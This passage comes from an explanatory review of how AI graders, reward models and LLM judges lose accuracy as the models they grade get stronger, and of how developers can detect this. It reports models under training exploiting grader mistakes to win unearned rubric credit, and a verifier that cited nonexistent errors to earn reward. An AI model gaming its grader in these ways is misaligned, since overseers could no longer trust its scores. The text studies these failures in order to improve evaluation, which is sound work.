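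*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts and answers mostly from 20 different models. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. These scores predict fairly well how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several answers, but they are less predictive of how useful it is for training. Among strong reward models that were well matched to the model in training, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, yet the trained models all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. A reward model built from a different model family than the model in training could give considerably worse results, whatever its benchmark score.

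### Training against rubrics

For open-ended tasks, many developers now train models against rubrics, which are checklists like those in *HealthBench*. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate two graders stayed during this kind of training. The researchers first validated the graders against a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on answers from Qwen2.5-7B before this training, then trained the model against each grader.

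Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria the grader had newly begun to credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
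| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These shares would be higher than the grader's overall error rate even without exploitation, because a noisy grader keeps making mistakes that count as "new" credits. They would also rise if the model stopped improving, because there would be fewer real gains to credit. But scores on *HealthBench*, which wasn't used in training, suggest that the model got worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the medical model's *HealthBench* score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the end of training.

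A grader with 92% agreement stayed accurate when used as a training target, and one with 83% did not, but each result comes from a single run judged against a panel of models. I expect the safe level of agreement to depend on how long the training lasts.

An accurate grader can still miss qualities that its rubric doesn't cover. The panel compared the medical model trained against GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained one. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without one. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.91 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Validating the grader on each criterion separately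 would not reveal this difference between rubric-based and overall judgments.

Several groups therefore change the rubric during training:

- *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria by comparing pairs of the model's current answers, and gained up to 8 percentage points over fixed human-written rubrics.
- *DR Tulu* (2025) adds criteria that penalize bad habits as they appear, such as answering in Python code when nobody asked for it.
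- *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that every answer now meets, which no longer separate good answers from better ones. In a comparison from the same starting point, the updated rubric's lead over the old one grew from 0.12 points after 5 steps to 0.79 after 20.

*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs weak rubrics before training begins, which can't deal with habits that only emerge later.

### Training the grader alongside the model

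Other systems improve the grader as the model improves. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used marks from mathematicians to train a verifier to mark proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark but citing errors that didn't exist, so they also trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported errors were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its marks. However, those quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it, so some of the rise could be overoptimization.

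The verifier then graded a proof writer's work during training, and the new proofs became training material for the next verifier. In the last two rounds, no human marked these proofs. The verifier checked each one many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed any errors it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of them, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues say these automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no figure. If the verifier missed an error every time, the flawed proof would enter the training data labeled as correct, and retraining would reinforce the mistake.

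The final results suggest that this was not a serious problem on contest mathematics. For each problem, the system generated and refined many proofs and kept those that the verifier scored highest. This kind of selection favors proofs that the verifier overrates. Experts nevertheless gave the selected proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human scored 90, and full marks on five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs for fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, and where a solution was incomplete, the system had usually identified the real gap. This is good evidence that a grader can stay accurate on a model trained against it, though it comes from only 24 problems across three contests.

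*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of updating more directly, with a single model that both writes and checks answers. When the checker was frozen, its error rate rose as the writer improved, and results were worse on all five benchmarks compared. When both were trained together, the checker's error rate fell. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates updates in the same way for tasks with no answer key, because a model's typical mistakes change as it learns. *VeriFine* (2026) adds human guidance when checking becomes the bottleneck, which gives the grader a source of correction outside the loop.

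### Graders used only for evaluation

Little of this evidence shows how fast a grader loses accuracy when no model is trained against it. The 65% of wrong credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment came from a model trained on that grader's own verdicts, and another developer's new model might not exploit the same mistakes. Greater capability alone didn't make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion. But Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a grader.

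A grader can lose accuracy even when it isn't used as a training target. Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, a simple metric that counts words shared with a reference summary. It matched people's preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from their ordinary models, but only about 50% on summaries from the better models they had trained with human feedback, even though that training never used ROUGE. The better models' summaries may have been harder to rank because they were closer in quality. But the reward models still matched people's preferences 62% of the time on such summaries, so there were differences left to detect.

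Developers who use a grader only for evaluation still select on its scores when they try several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Meta's developers did this when they used reward scores to choose between candidates for Llama 2. Suppose ten versions differ in true average score with a standard deviation of one point, and the grader's error on each version's average has the same spread. The winner will score about 2.2 points above the mean, and 1.1 of those points will be error. Grading more outputs won't remove this error if the grader overrates some trait of the winning version. Choosing once among ten versions is far weaker selection than training, but differences of a point or two often decide which model ranks first.

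Using one grader for training and another for evaluation helps only if they make different mistakes. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made nearly the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. A model that learns to exploit one grader may therefore also get inflated scores from another. Evaluators also can't always know whether someone has trained a model against the grader. The organizers of the 2025 translation contest had to work out which teams had probably tuned their systems to the metrics.

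## When human experts can no longer supply the standard

Revalidating a grader and refreshing a reward model both require new expert labels, much as a laboratory needs reference standards with higher values to extend an instrument's range. A developer can therefore extend a grader's range only to outputs that experts can mark correctly, and marking them correctly gets harder as models approach the experts' own ability.

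### What wrong labels do to a validation

Suppose experts pass 95% of correct outputs and catch 70% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A developer uses the experts' labels to validate a grader that never makes a mistake, though nobody knows this.

| Measured against the experts | Original model (50% correct) | Stronger model (90% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 76% | 97% |
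| Apparent specificity | 93% | 61% |

Out of 1,000 outputs from the stronger model, the experts label 115 as wrong, but 45 of those are correct. The perfect grader passes all 45, so its specificity appears to be 70/115, or 61%. The developer would conclude that the grader had become much worse at catching errors, though neither the grader nor the experts had changed.

Bad labels can also hide a grader's faults. A grader that made exactly the same mistakes as the experts would score 100% throughout the table while missing 30% of wrong outputs. Developers who tune a grader on expert labels may well teach it some of the experts' blind spots, and checking it against more labels of the same kind won't reveal them.

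### Human translations that no longer rank first

In some years of the translation contest, linguists marked errors in the human reference translations as well as in the machine translations, so the references can be ranked among the systems. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ranked the references this way for 2022 to 2024 in *REBEAL*.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of human reference | Reference segments with a marked error |
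|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German (two references) | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% and 35.6% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English–German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% and 47.6% |
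| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

A human reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. The language pairs changed from year to year, but English–German, the only pair present in all three years, shows the same decline.

The references probably ranked lower because the machine translations improved, not because the references got worse. The English–Spanish reference had the fewest flawed segments and still ranked eighth, while the English–Chinese one had errors in 86.2% of its segments and ranked first. Kim and colleagues note that the shares of flawed segments also depend on how each year's annotators worked.

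In 2024 the best system beat the best reference by only 0.13 to 0.43 penalty points per segment, where a minor error counts as one point. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) used a different rating method in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and the human reference was in the winning group in seven of 11 language pairs.

These references also aren't the best that people can do. Tom Kocmi, one of the contest's organizers, told the trade publication Slator that the translators face fatigue and time pressure and may not start from machine output. WMT (2026) announced that any references for the 2026 contest would be machine translations that people had corrected, or ones that a program had selected. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives some support to this change. Its model-based grader gave corrected machine translations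 an average rank of 1.3 and human translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3, although the grader may just be biased toward translations that stay close to the structure of the original.

### How a flawed reference penalizes better work

BLEU and chrF score a system's output by how closely it matches a reference. If the reference has a date wrong, a system that gets the date right loses points, and one that makes the same mistake gains them. The same thing happens in Dorner and colleagues' yes/no example, where the grader's own answers serve as the reference.

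The problem grows as systems improve, because reference errors account for a larger share of the differences between system and reference. Suppose 10% of a reference's segments contain an error and the system's errors fall in other segments. A system with errors in 30% of segments then differs from the reference in 40%, and three quarters of those differences are system errors. A system with errors in only 5% differs in 15%, and two thirds of those differences are reference errors. Even with a perfect reference, some differences would not be system errors, because a good translation can use different words.

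Kim and colleagues planted errors in reference translations and rescored the same machine translations. For five of the seven kinds of error, the ranking of nine systems hardly changed. Wrong names changed it most, reversing the order of six to eight of the 36 pairs of systems when scored with chrF.

That last result is hard to interpret. The same translations scored 43 points higher on chrF, on average, when the reference contained wrong names, even though a wrong name should match fewer characters. GPT-5.5 wrote the altered references, which were perhaps closer to the machine translations in other ways.

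They also looked at natural errors in references, using 288 English–German segments with two human translations each. They took a translation with no marked errors and scored it using the other as the reference. The chrF score averaged 59.9 when the reference was also clean and 52.2 when it was flawed. But the score from a metric that uses no reference fell too, by even more relative to its usual spread, so the segments with flawed references were probably harder. chrF's correlation with human marks also fell from 0.14 to −0.16, but it is unclear what this means when none of the translations being scored had a marked error.

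Ten language pairs in the 2026 contest had no human reference, so *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) built substitutes. Seven models translated each document, and the references were chosen from these versions using automatic metrics. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the chosen translations. When chrF was used to score the contest's systems against these references, GPT-5.5 came first, but human raters placed it eighth.

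The machine-made references were still good enough for ranking most systems. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, chrF's scores for 30 systems had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human ones.

### How often experts disagree

Experts can mark outputs directly, without writing a reference, but they often disagree. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level mathematics problems, and each problem's author marks the models' proofs from 0 to 3. To test the marking, several mathematicians independently marked answers to 18 of the problems, giving 144 pairwise comparisons. The two graders gave the same mark in 56.2% of comparisons and were within a point of each other in 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.40.

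They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the reasoning contained a logical error. Some second graders failed a solution because they didn't know of a result it cited. This could happen more often as models draw on more of the literature than any one mathematician has read. The official marks are probably more reliable than the test suggests, because the authors know their own problems best.

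People who rate translations also have difficulty agreeing. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared human raters with four models on three sets of translations, one of which covered 70 language pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing tentative conclusions. On the 2025 contest's translations, human raters fell below that threshold for nearly every language pair and type of text.

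People also agreed less about minor errors than about major ones. On translations from 2023, the F1 score between two human raters was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors and 0.10 for identifying segments with no errors. On the 2025 translations, which used a simpler marking scheme, the last figure was 0.47. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors increasingly decide how the best systems rank, so human labels are less reliable for the errors that matter most when developers compare those systems.

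People still caught one gross failure that the models missed. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The human raters gave these zero and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha above 0.90. The models gave them high scores, despite instructions to give zero for the wrong language or variant.

### Graders that appear to beat people

Combining several experts' ratings into one label, usually their average or median, can make a grader look better than people when it is not.

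Suppose each person's rating is the true quality plus independent noise of equal variance. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.50. The average of nine people's ratings contains much less noise, so a tenth person's ratings correlate with it at

1 / √[(1 + 1)(1 + 1/9)] = 0.67

A grader exactly as noisy as a person would also reach 0.67. Anyone who compared that with the 0.50 between two people would wrongly conclude that the grader was better than a human.

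In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found this effect when they reanalyzed three software benchmarks. In one, nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. Agreement between the grader, Mistral Large, and the students' median rating was 0.28 (Krippendorff's alpha), while the students' agreement with one another was 0.23. But when the researchers compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40. The students' lead over the grader was not statistically significant in so small a sample, but the grader no longer appeared to be ahead.

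Looking only at disputed items also makes a grader look better than it is compared with human raters. On summaries of code where all three human raters disagreed about how well the summary covered the content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. The raters' low agreement was expected, because these summaries were selected for their disagreement. He et al. then put one of the human raters in the grader's place and used the other two to pick the disputed summaries. The human beat the other two by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with leads of 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo in the same test.

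People did better overall on all three benchmarks. The newer Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older graders.

In translation, *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* found that the best metrics often matched or outranked human raters. Some metrics may be better judges than some raters. But when raters agree little with one another, a metric can easily outrank one of them, and agreement scores alone can't show whether the metric or the rater is right.

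### Whether better outputs mislead people

There is little direct evidence on whether experts become less accurate as outputs become more convincing. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), an answer's depth and number of references strongly influenced human evaluators' satisfaction, even when its quality was doubtful. Dense information also kept them from noticing contradictions and factual errors.

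Schmitt and colleagues describe something similar in mathematics. A wrong proof often contains a single false claim or extra assumption, which the model states confidently, for example by calling it a well-known result. Different models sometimes take the same false shortcut, so a reader who compares their proofs may be wrongly reassured by the agreement. These observations make it plausible that people miss more of a strong model's errors than a weak model's, but they don't measure how many more.

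Experts may also miss differences because of how researchers ask them to judge. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) re-examined a machine translation system that an earlier study had rated equal to professional translators. When professional translators compared whole documents, they preferred the human translations.

Developers could measure experts' accuracy the way Zhou and colleagues measured the accuracy of graders. Experts would mark answers from weaker and stronger models to questions with a hidden answer key.

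### Other sources of reference labels

Adding expert raters reduces random error but not errors the raters share. If ten mathematicians misjudge an answer because none of them knows the relevant theorem, averaging their marks won't correct the mistake. Changing the task may help more than adding raters. Almaghout and colleagues cite research in which raters agreed more when they marked two translations side by side, and the 2026 contest showed raters three translations at a time.

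In another experiment that Almaghout and colleagues cite, expert raters who saw errors suggested by AI marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without help, and the work cost 24% less. Some of the extra marks are probably real errors that unaided raters overlook, but others may be false alarms that raters accepted. False alarms could be common, since Kanojia and colleagues found that one automatic metric marked 6.77 errors per paragraph where a human marked 0.72. The labels are also no longer independent of AI, so a grader related to the AI that made the suggestions may agree with them too often. Having other experts label a sample without help would show how much the suggestions changed the labels.

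Some properties of an output are easy to check even if its overall quality is not. When Kanojia and colleagues first chose references by automatic scores, 154 of the 3,277 documents appeared to be in the wrong language, including 54 of the 198 for Kazakh, nearly all of which were in fluent Russian. None of the three metrics detected the problem, but a simple language-identification program did. Nine of the 154 were actually Indonesian texts that the program had mistaken for Malay.

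The parts of a task that are easy to check may not represent the whole. Many *IMProofBench* problems come with follow-up questions that have a single right answer, which a program can mark. On the 40 problems where experts also marked the proofs, the correlation between follow-up scores and proof marks was only 0.51. A grader validated only on the follow-up answers could still be poor at judging proofs.

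Later outcomes can settle some questions better than experts can, such as whether a forecast came true or a software repair kept working. But an outcome may depend partly on luck, and it may arrive after the graded model is out of use. Outcomes also usually exist only for outputs that somebody used. If a developer uses only the outputs that the grader passes, the outcomes show what share of those were right, but not how many good outputs the grader rejected. To calculate the grader's sensitivity or specificity, the developer would also have to try some of the rejected outputs, which may be unsafe.

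**Formal proof checking.** A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, however long or unfamiliar the argument is. This is the only standard here that doesn't weaken as models get stronger. But the check shows only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be the statement people had in mind. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone formalizes it but leaves out the condition that the numbers are positive, a model can correctly disprove the formal statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An expert therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

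Formal checking also covers only mathematics and software with a precise specification. Before it can label an ordinary written proof, somebody has to translate the proof into the formal language. A successful translation shows that the argument works, provided the translator didn't repair it along the way. A failed attempt doesn't show that the proof is wrong, so correct proofs are much easier to label this way than the flawed ones needed to measure specificity.

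## Signs that a grader has left its calibrated range

Validating a grader again takes time because experts have to label new outputs, and their labels can be wrong for the best ones. Several patterns might give early warning that a grader has left its calibrated range and that a new validation is worth doing. Before relying on a pattern, a developer needs to know why leaving that range would produce it, how to measure it, what else could cause it, and whether any study has linked it to lost accuracy.

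Any pattern in a grader's verdicts may come from a change in the grader instead of the graded model, because many graders are commercial models that the provider can update without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two causes with a fixed set of items that people labelled before monitoring began. The grader marks these items again at intervals. Since the items and labels stay the same, any shift in the scores means the grader has changed.

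### Scores bunched at the top

A grader that gives nearly all of a model's outputs full marks may be failing to detect their flaws. The share of top scores for each graded model can be calculated from the existing grades. But a high share can also mean that the outputs are excellent or that the grader is lenient.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, five graders marked the same 1,200 answers from small dental-coaching models, so any differences in their marks came from the graders. Gemma-4-31B gave 84% of the answers the top mark for correctness, while GPT-6.1 Sol gave it to 29%.

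That study also offers a rough test of whether bunching matters. Two graders had given almost every answer full marks for relevance. The length limit had cut off 35 of the answers, and nearly all of these had run on into repeated, unrelated or invented text. Gemma-4-31B's average relevance score was 0.63 on those 35 answers, compared with 1.00 on comparable answers. Granite-4.2-30B's was 0.98, compared with 0.99. Both graders' scores were equally bunched, but only Gemma's fell much when the answers had an obvious fault. Bunching is therefore a reason to look at some of the outputs, but it is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen.

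### Verdicts that change with the order of the answers

When a grader can't distinguish the better of two answers, their order may decide the verdict. To measure this, a developer can have the grader compare each pair twice, once in each order, and count how often its preferred answer changes. The test works only for graders that compare answers.

Such flips are common. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four graders 1,200 pairs each and didn't allow ties. The flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

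Some flips are unrelated to the order of the answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two graders changed their verdicts on individual items between identical runs, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The same model still won overall in all ten runs. Repeating some comparisons in the same order shows how much of the flip rate comes from this noise.

The best evidence linking flips to accuracy comes from Feng and colleagues, who compared 13 graders. Graders that flipped more often also made more errors on two labelled benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.89. This result helps a developer choose between graders, but it doesn't show that a given grader flips more often when it becomes less accurate on a new model's outputs.

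Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, question how well the overall flip rate predicts a grader's accuracy. They had six graders rank 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality, then compared the rankings with human ones. Consistency across all pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.56, which wasn't statistically significant with only 12 data points. Consistency on the quarter of pairs that people had rated furthest apart correlated with accuracy at 0.90. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the readability pairs, yet it ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%.

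Their explanation is that a flip between two nearly equal texts barely affects a ranking, while a flip between very different texts is strong evidence of error. Developers usually compare a new model with close rivals, so the flip rate could rise even if the grader's accuracy had not changed. Comparing the new model's answers with those of a much weaker model would make flips more informative, though a grader could pass that test and still miss subtle errors.

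Checking both orders also doubles the number of comparisons the grader must make. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reduces this extra grading by using the grader's internal activations during a single comparison to predict whether its verdict would change if the order were swapped. The method requires access to those activations, and a verdict it predicts to be consistent can still be wrong.

### Why repeatable verdicts can still be biased

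Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 graders on three benchmarks. For 16 of the graders, they measured repeatability (how often a grader gives the same verdict when shown the same pair again) and position bias (how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%).

| Grader | Repeatability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

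Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader in the study, but it chose the answer in one of the two positions in about 69% of its comparisons. On JudgeBench, the set of difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, its kappa was 0.29, the third lowest. High repeatability does not imply accuracy, because a grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable even though its verdicts would carry no information about which answer was better.

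Flip rates tended to rise on harder material. Seven of the 16 graders flipped at least 1.5 times as often on JudgeBench as on the easier MT-Bench, and Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. Average repeatability fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, so a developer tracking repeatability alone would have noticed little change.

Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks before using a grader:

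- Report kappa or a similar statistic alongside raw agreement.
- Compare answers in both orders.
- Repeat the grading at least three times.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correctness.

The last check matters because Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench. The study turned off extended reasoning in the models that have it, so those graders might do better in normal use.

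### Disagreement among graders

If several graders mark the same outputs, a developer can track how their rate of disagreement changes from one graded model to the next. Graders should disagree more often on outputs that are hard to judge, because they will make different mistakes.

If two graders disagree often enough, at least one of them must be inaccurate. For example, if two pass/fail graders disagree on 30% of outputs, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one is wrong on 15% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning to find every set of error rates that fits the graders' verdicts, including those with correlated errors. This reasoning doesn't show which grader is faulty.

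Smaller splits between graders can show which individual items are less likely to be graded correctly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, which implies about 63% on the items where they disagreed.

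More disagreement among graders on a new model doesn't necessarily mean less accuracy. Graders also disagree because one is stricter or the criteria are vague, and people may disagree about the same items. In the dental study, GPT-6.1 Sol reported invented claims in 39% of one model's answers, while the other four graders reported them in 5% to 20%. It could have been the only grader that was wrong or the only one that was right, and without expert labels nobody could tell.

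### Low or erratic confidence

Some graders report their confidence or give a probability from which developers can calculate it. This confidence should fall when an output is unfamiliar. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a grader chose which of two stories was more like a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people no more often than chance when its confidence was 2 or 3, but agreed with confident human raters about 95% to 97% of the time when its confidence was 5.

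Low confidence was therefore a good but rare warning, since the grader rated its confidence 5 on most items. A rating of 4 was also hard to interpret. The grader agreed moderately with people who were unsure, but only at chance level with people who were confident.

A result in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) is more worrying for new models. They took an early reward model that judged summaries and randomly changed more and more words in the summaries. With small changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. Confidence fell to match accuracy only when the text had become very strange. A new chatbot's answers are presumably much closer to the old ones than scrambled text is, so they would fall in the range where confidence was least reliable.

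Developers often use a grader's confidence to decide which outputs to send to people, assuming that its more confident judgments are more often right. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail on new data, and trains a separate confidence estimate to make higher confidence match higher accuracy again. The assumption can also fail when a grader chooses among many answers, because its probability is divided among more options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the grader shortlist answers first, then either pick one or decline to choose.

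Many graders give no usable measure of confidence. Most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't release the probabilities needed to calculate one, and an ordinary reward model gives only a score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a range whose width is meant to reflect its uncertainty. Even when a grader gives probabilities, Afrin and Shihab proved that no test on unlabelled outputs can rule out that they have become misleading on a new task.

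### Outputs unlike the validation set

A more direct approach is to measure how much a new model's outputs differ from those in the validation set. Length and formatting are easy to compare. Researchers have also built detectors that look for such differences using a reward model's scores or its internal representation of a text.

LeVine and colleagues tested a simple detector of unusual inputs that uses only the reward model's scores. When they translated summaries from English into French, Spanish and German, the reward model's accuracy fell from 72% to 66%. The detector ranked a translated pair as more unusual than an English one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that classified 95% of one kind of pair correctly, it misclassified 71% of the other kind. The detector is too unreliable to judge single outputs, but averaging its results over thousands of outputs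 might still reveal a shift.

Newer detectors use the reward model's internals. To detect responses that exploit the reward model, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far a response lies from ordinary ones in the model's internal space. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) adds a second output that indicates whether a response belongs to a category the reward model judges well or badly. This method requires knowing those categories in advance.

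The clearest link to accuracy comes from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the answer's score. They had a small Llama model generate up to 512 answers to each school arithmetic problem and kept the one with the best score.

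With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the model chose from all 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy ended at 81.1%. The penalty worked much less well when the small network learned to predict a random network's representation instead of the reward model's. The penalty therefore seems to work by detecting answers that are unusual for the grader in particular.

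On varied reasoning tasks that the detector hadn't been trained on, the reward model's final choices were right only 1.7% of the time. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer raised accuracy to 22.1%.

All the answers in that experiment came from one weak model, so an unusual answer was probably a bad one, but a stronger model's answer may be unusual because it is better. A detector would also flag harmless changes, such as a new style of heading. It might miss the subtle errors that Zhou and colleagues found in stronger models' solutions, because those errors look much like correct work.

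### Rankings that contradict tests with checkable answers

A developer can also compare the grader's ranking of models with their ranking on a test that has an answer key. The strongest warning sign is a new model that beats its predecessors on the test but gets lower scores from the grader. The imperfect graders in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* would produce this pattern, because they underrated models more accurate than themselves. They also tended to overrate models from their own developer, so a surprisingly high rank for a model from the grader's developer is also a warning sign.

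Comparing the grader's ranking of models with an answer key's ranking is most convincing when both are based on the same outputs, as in Fiedler's biology test, where the answer key showed that the grader had put the wrong model ahead. If the questions differ, the rankings may reflect different abilities, such as finding answers and writing proofs on *IMProofBench*. A small change in order among models with similar scores is weak evidence of a grading problem, but if one model drops far in the ranking, it is worth having an expert check the grading.

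### Screening graders without ground truth

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* combines several of these signs into a sequence of checks that narrows down the candidate graders before experts are involved. The first check looks for missing, constant or off-scale scores. Gemma-4-31B left at least one score missing on 10% of answers, and the same scores were missing when the researchers ran it again. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also records whether a program can read each verdict. A new model's longer answers could well make such failures more common.

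The next check used two commercial graders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as the standard. A smaller grader passed on a quality, such as correctness or safety, if its ranking of the answers matched the commercial graders' rankings about as closely as those two rankings matched each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B passed on six of seven qualities. Granite-4.2-30B, the grader that had failed to detect the garbled answers, passed on one.

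Two independent checks pointed to the same weak grader, which is encouraging. But the standard was low, because the commercial graders' own rankings correlated at only 0.34 to 0.58. The rule also passed any grader for which the data showed no clear difference, so having less data made a pass more likely. The study acknowledges that graders can agree and still be inaccurate, and it proposes a final stage, which nobody has yet carried out, in which experts mark the answers without seeing the graders' scores.

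### Audits, planted errors and separate rates for each model

In an expert audit, experts mark a random sample of the new model's outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts. Disagreement between their marks and the verdicts is direct evidence that the grader has lost accuracy, although chance and the experts' own mistakes can make even a perfect grader look poor.

Developers should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each graded model. In the running example, the grader caught 80 of the original model's 100 wrong outputs and 10 of the stronger model's 20. The pooled sensitivity is 75% (90 of 120), which looks like a small decline from 80%, but sensitivity on the stronger model alone is 50%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* likewise recommends measuring a grader's errors against true answers for every pairing of grader and model. Fiedler's experiment showed how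 far J can differ even between two similar models.

Wrong outputs from a strong model are scarce, so developers may want to make some by planting errors in correct ones. If the grader passes more of these than it did with the old model's outputs, its specificity has probably fallen for that kind of error. This could be a false alarm if a planted change is harmless.

The larger risk is false reassurance, because planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The kind of error planted also affects the result. When *Judging Against the Reference* replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told graders to follow them, accuracy generally fell further with random replacements than with plausible ones. A developer who tried only one kind of replacement would have misjudged how often the graders ignored the reference.

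### When graders share the graded model's blind spots

Suppose a model and its grader have learned the same false version of a theorem. The model uses it in a proof, and the grader passes the proof with high confidence. A second grader trained on similar data also passes it, and the proof has no unusual features. The developer would see no sign of the error in the verdicts, and the model's score would go up.

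*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the mistakes of 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

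Shared errors reduce the value of a panel of graders. If n graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's effective size is

effective size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

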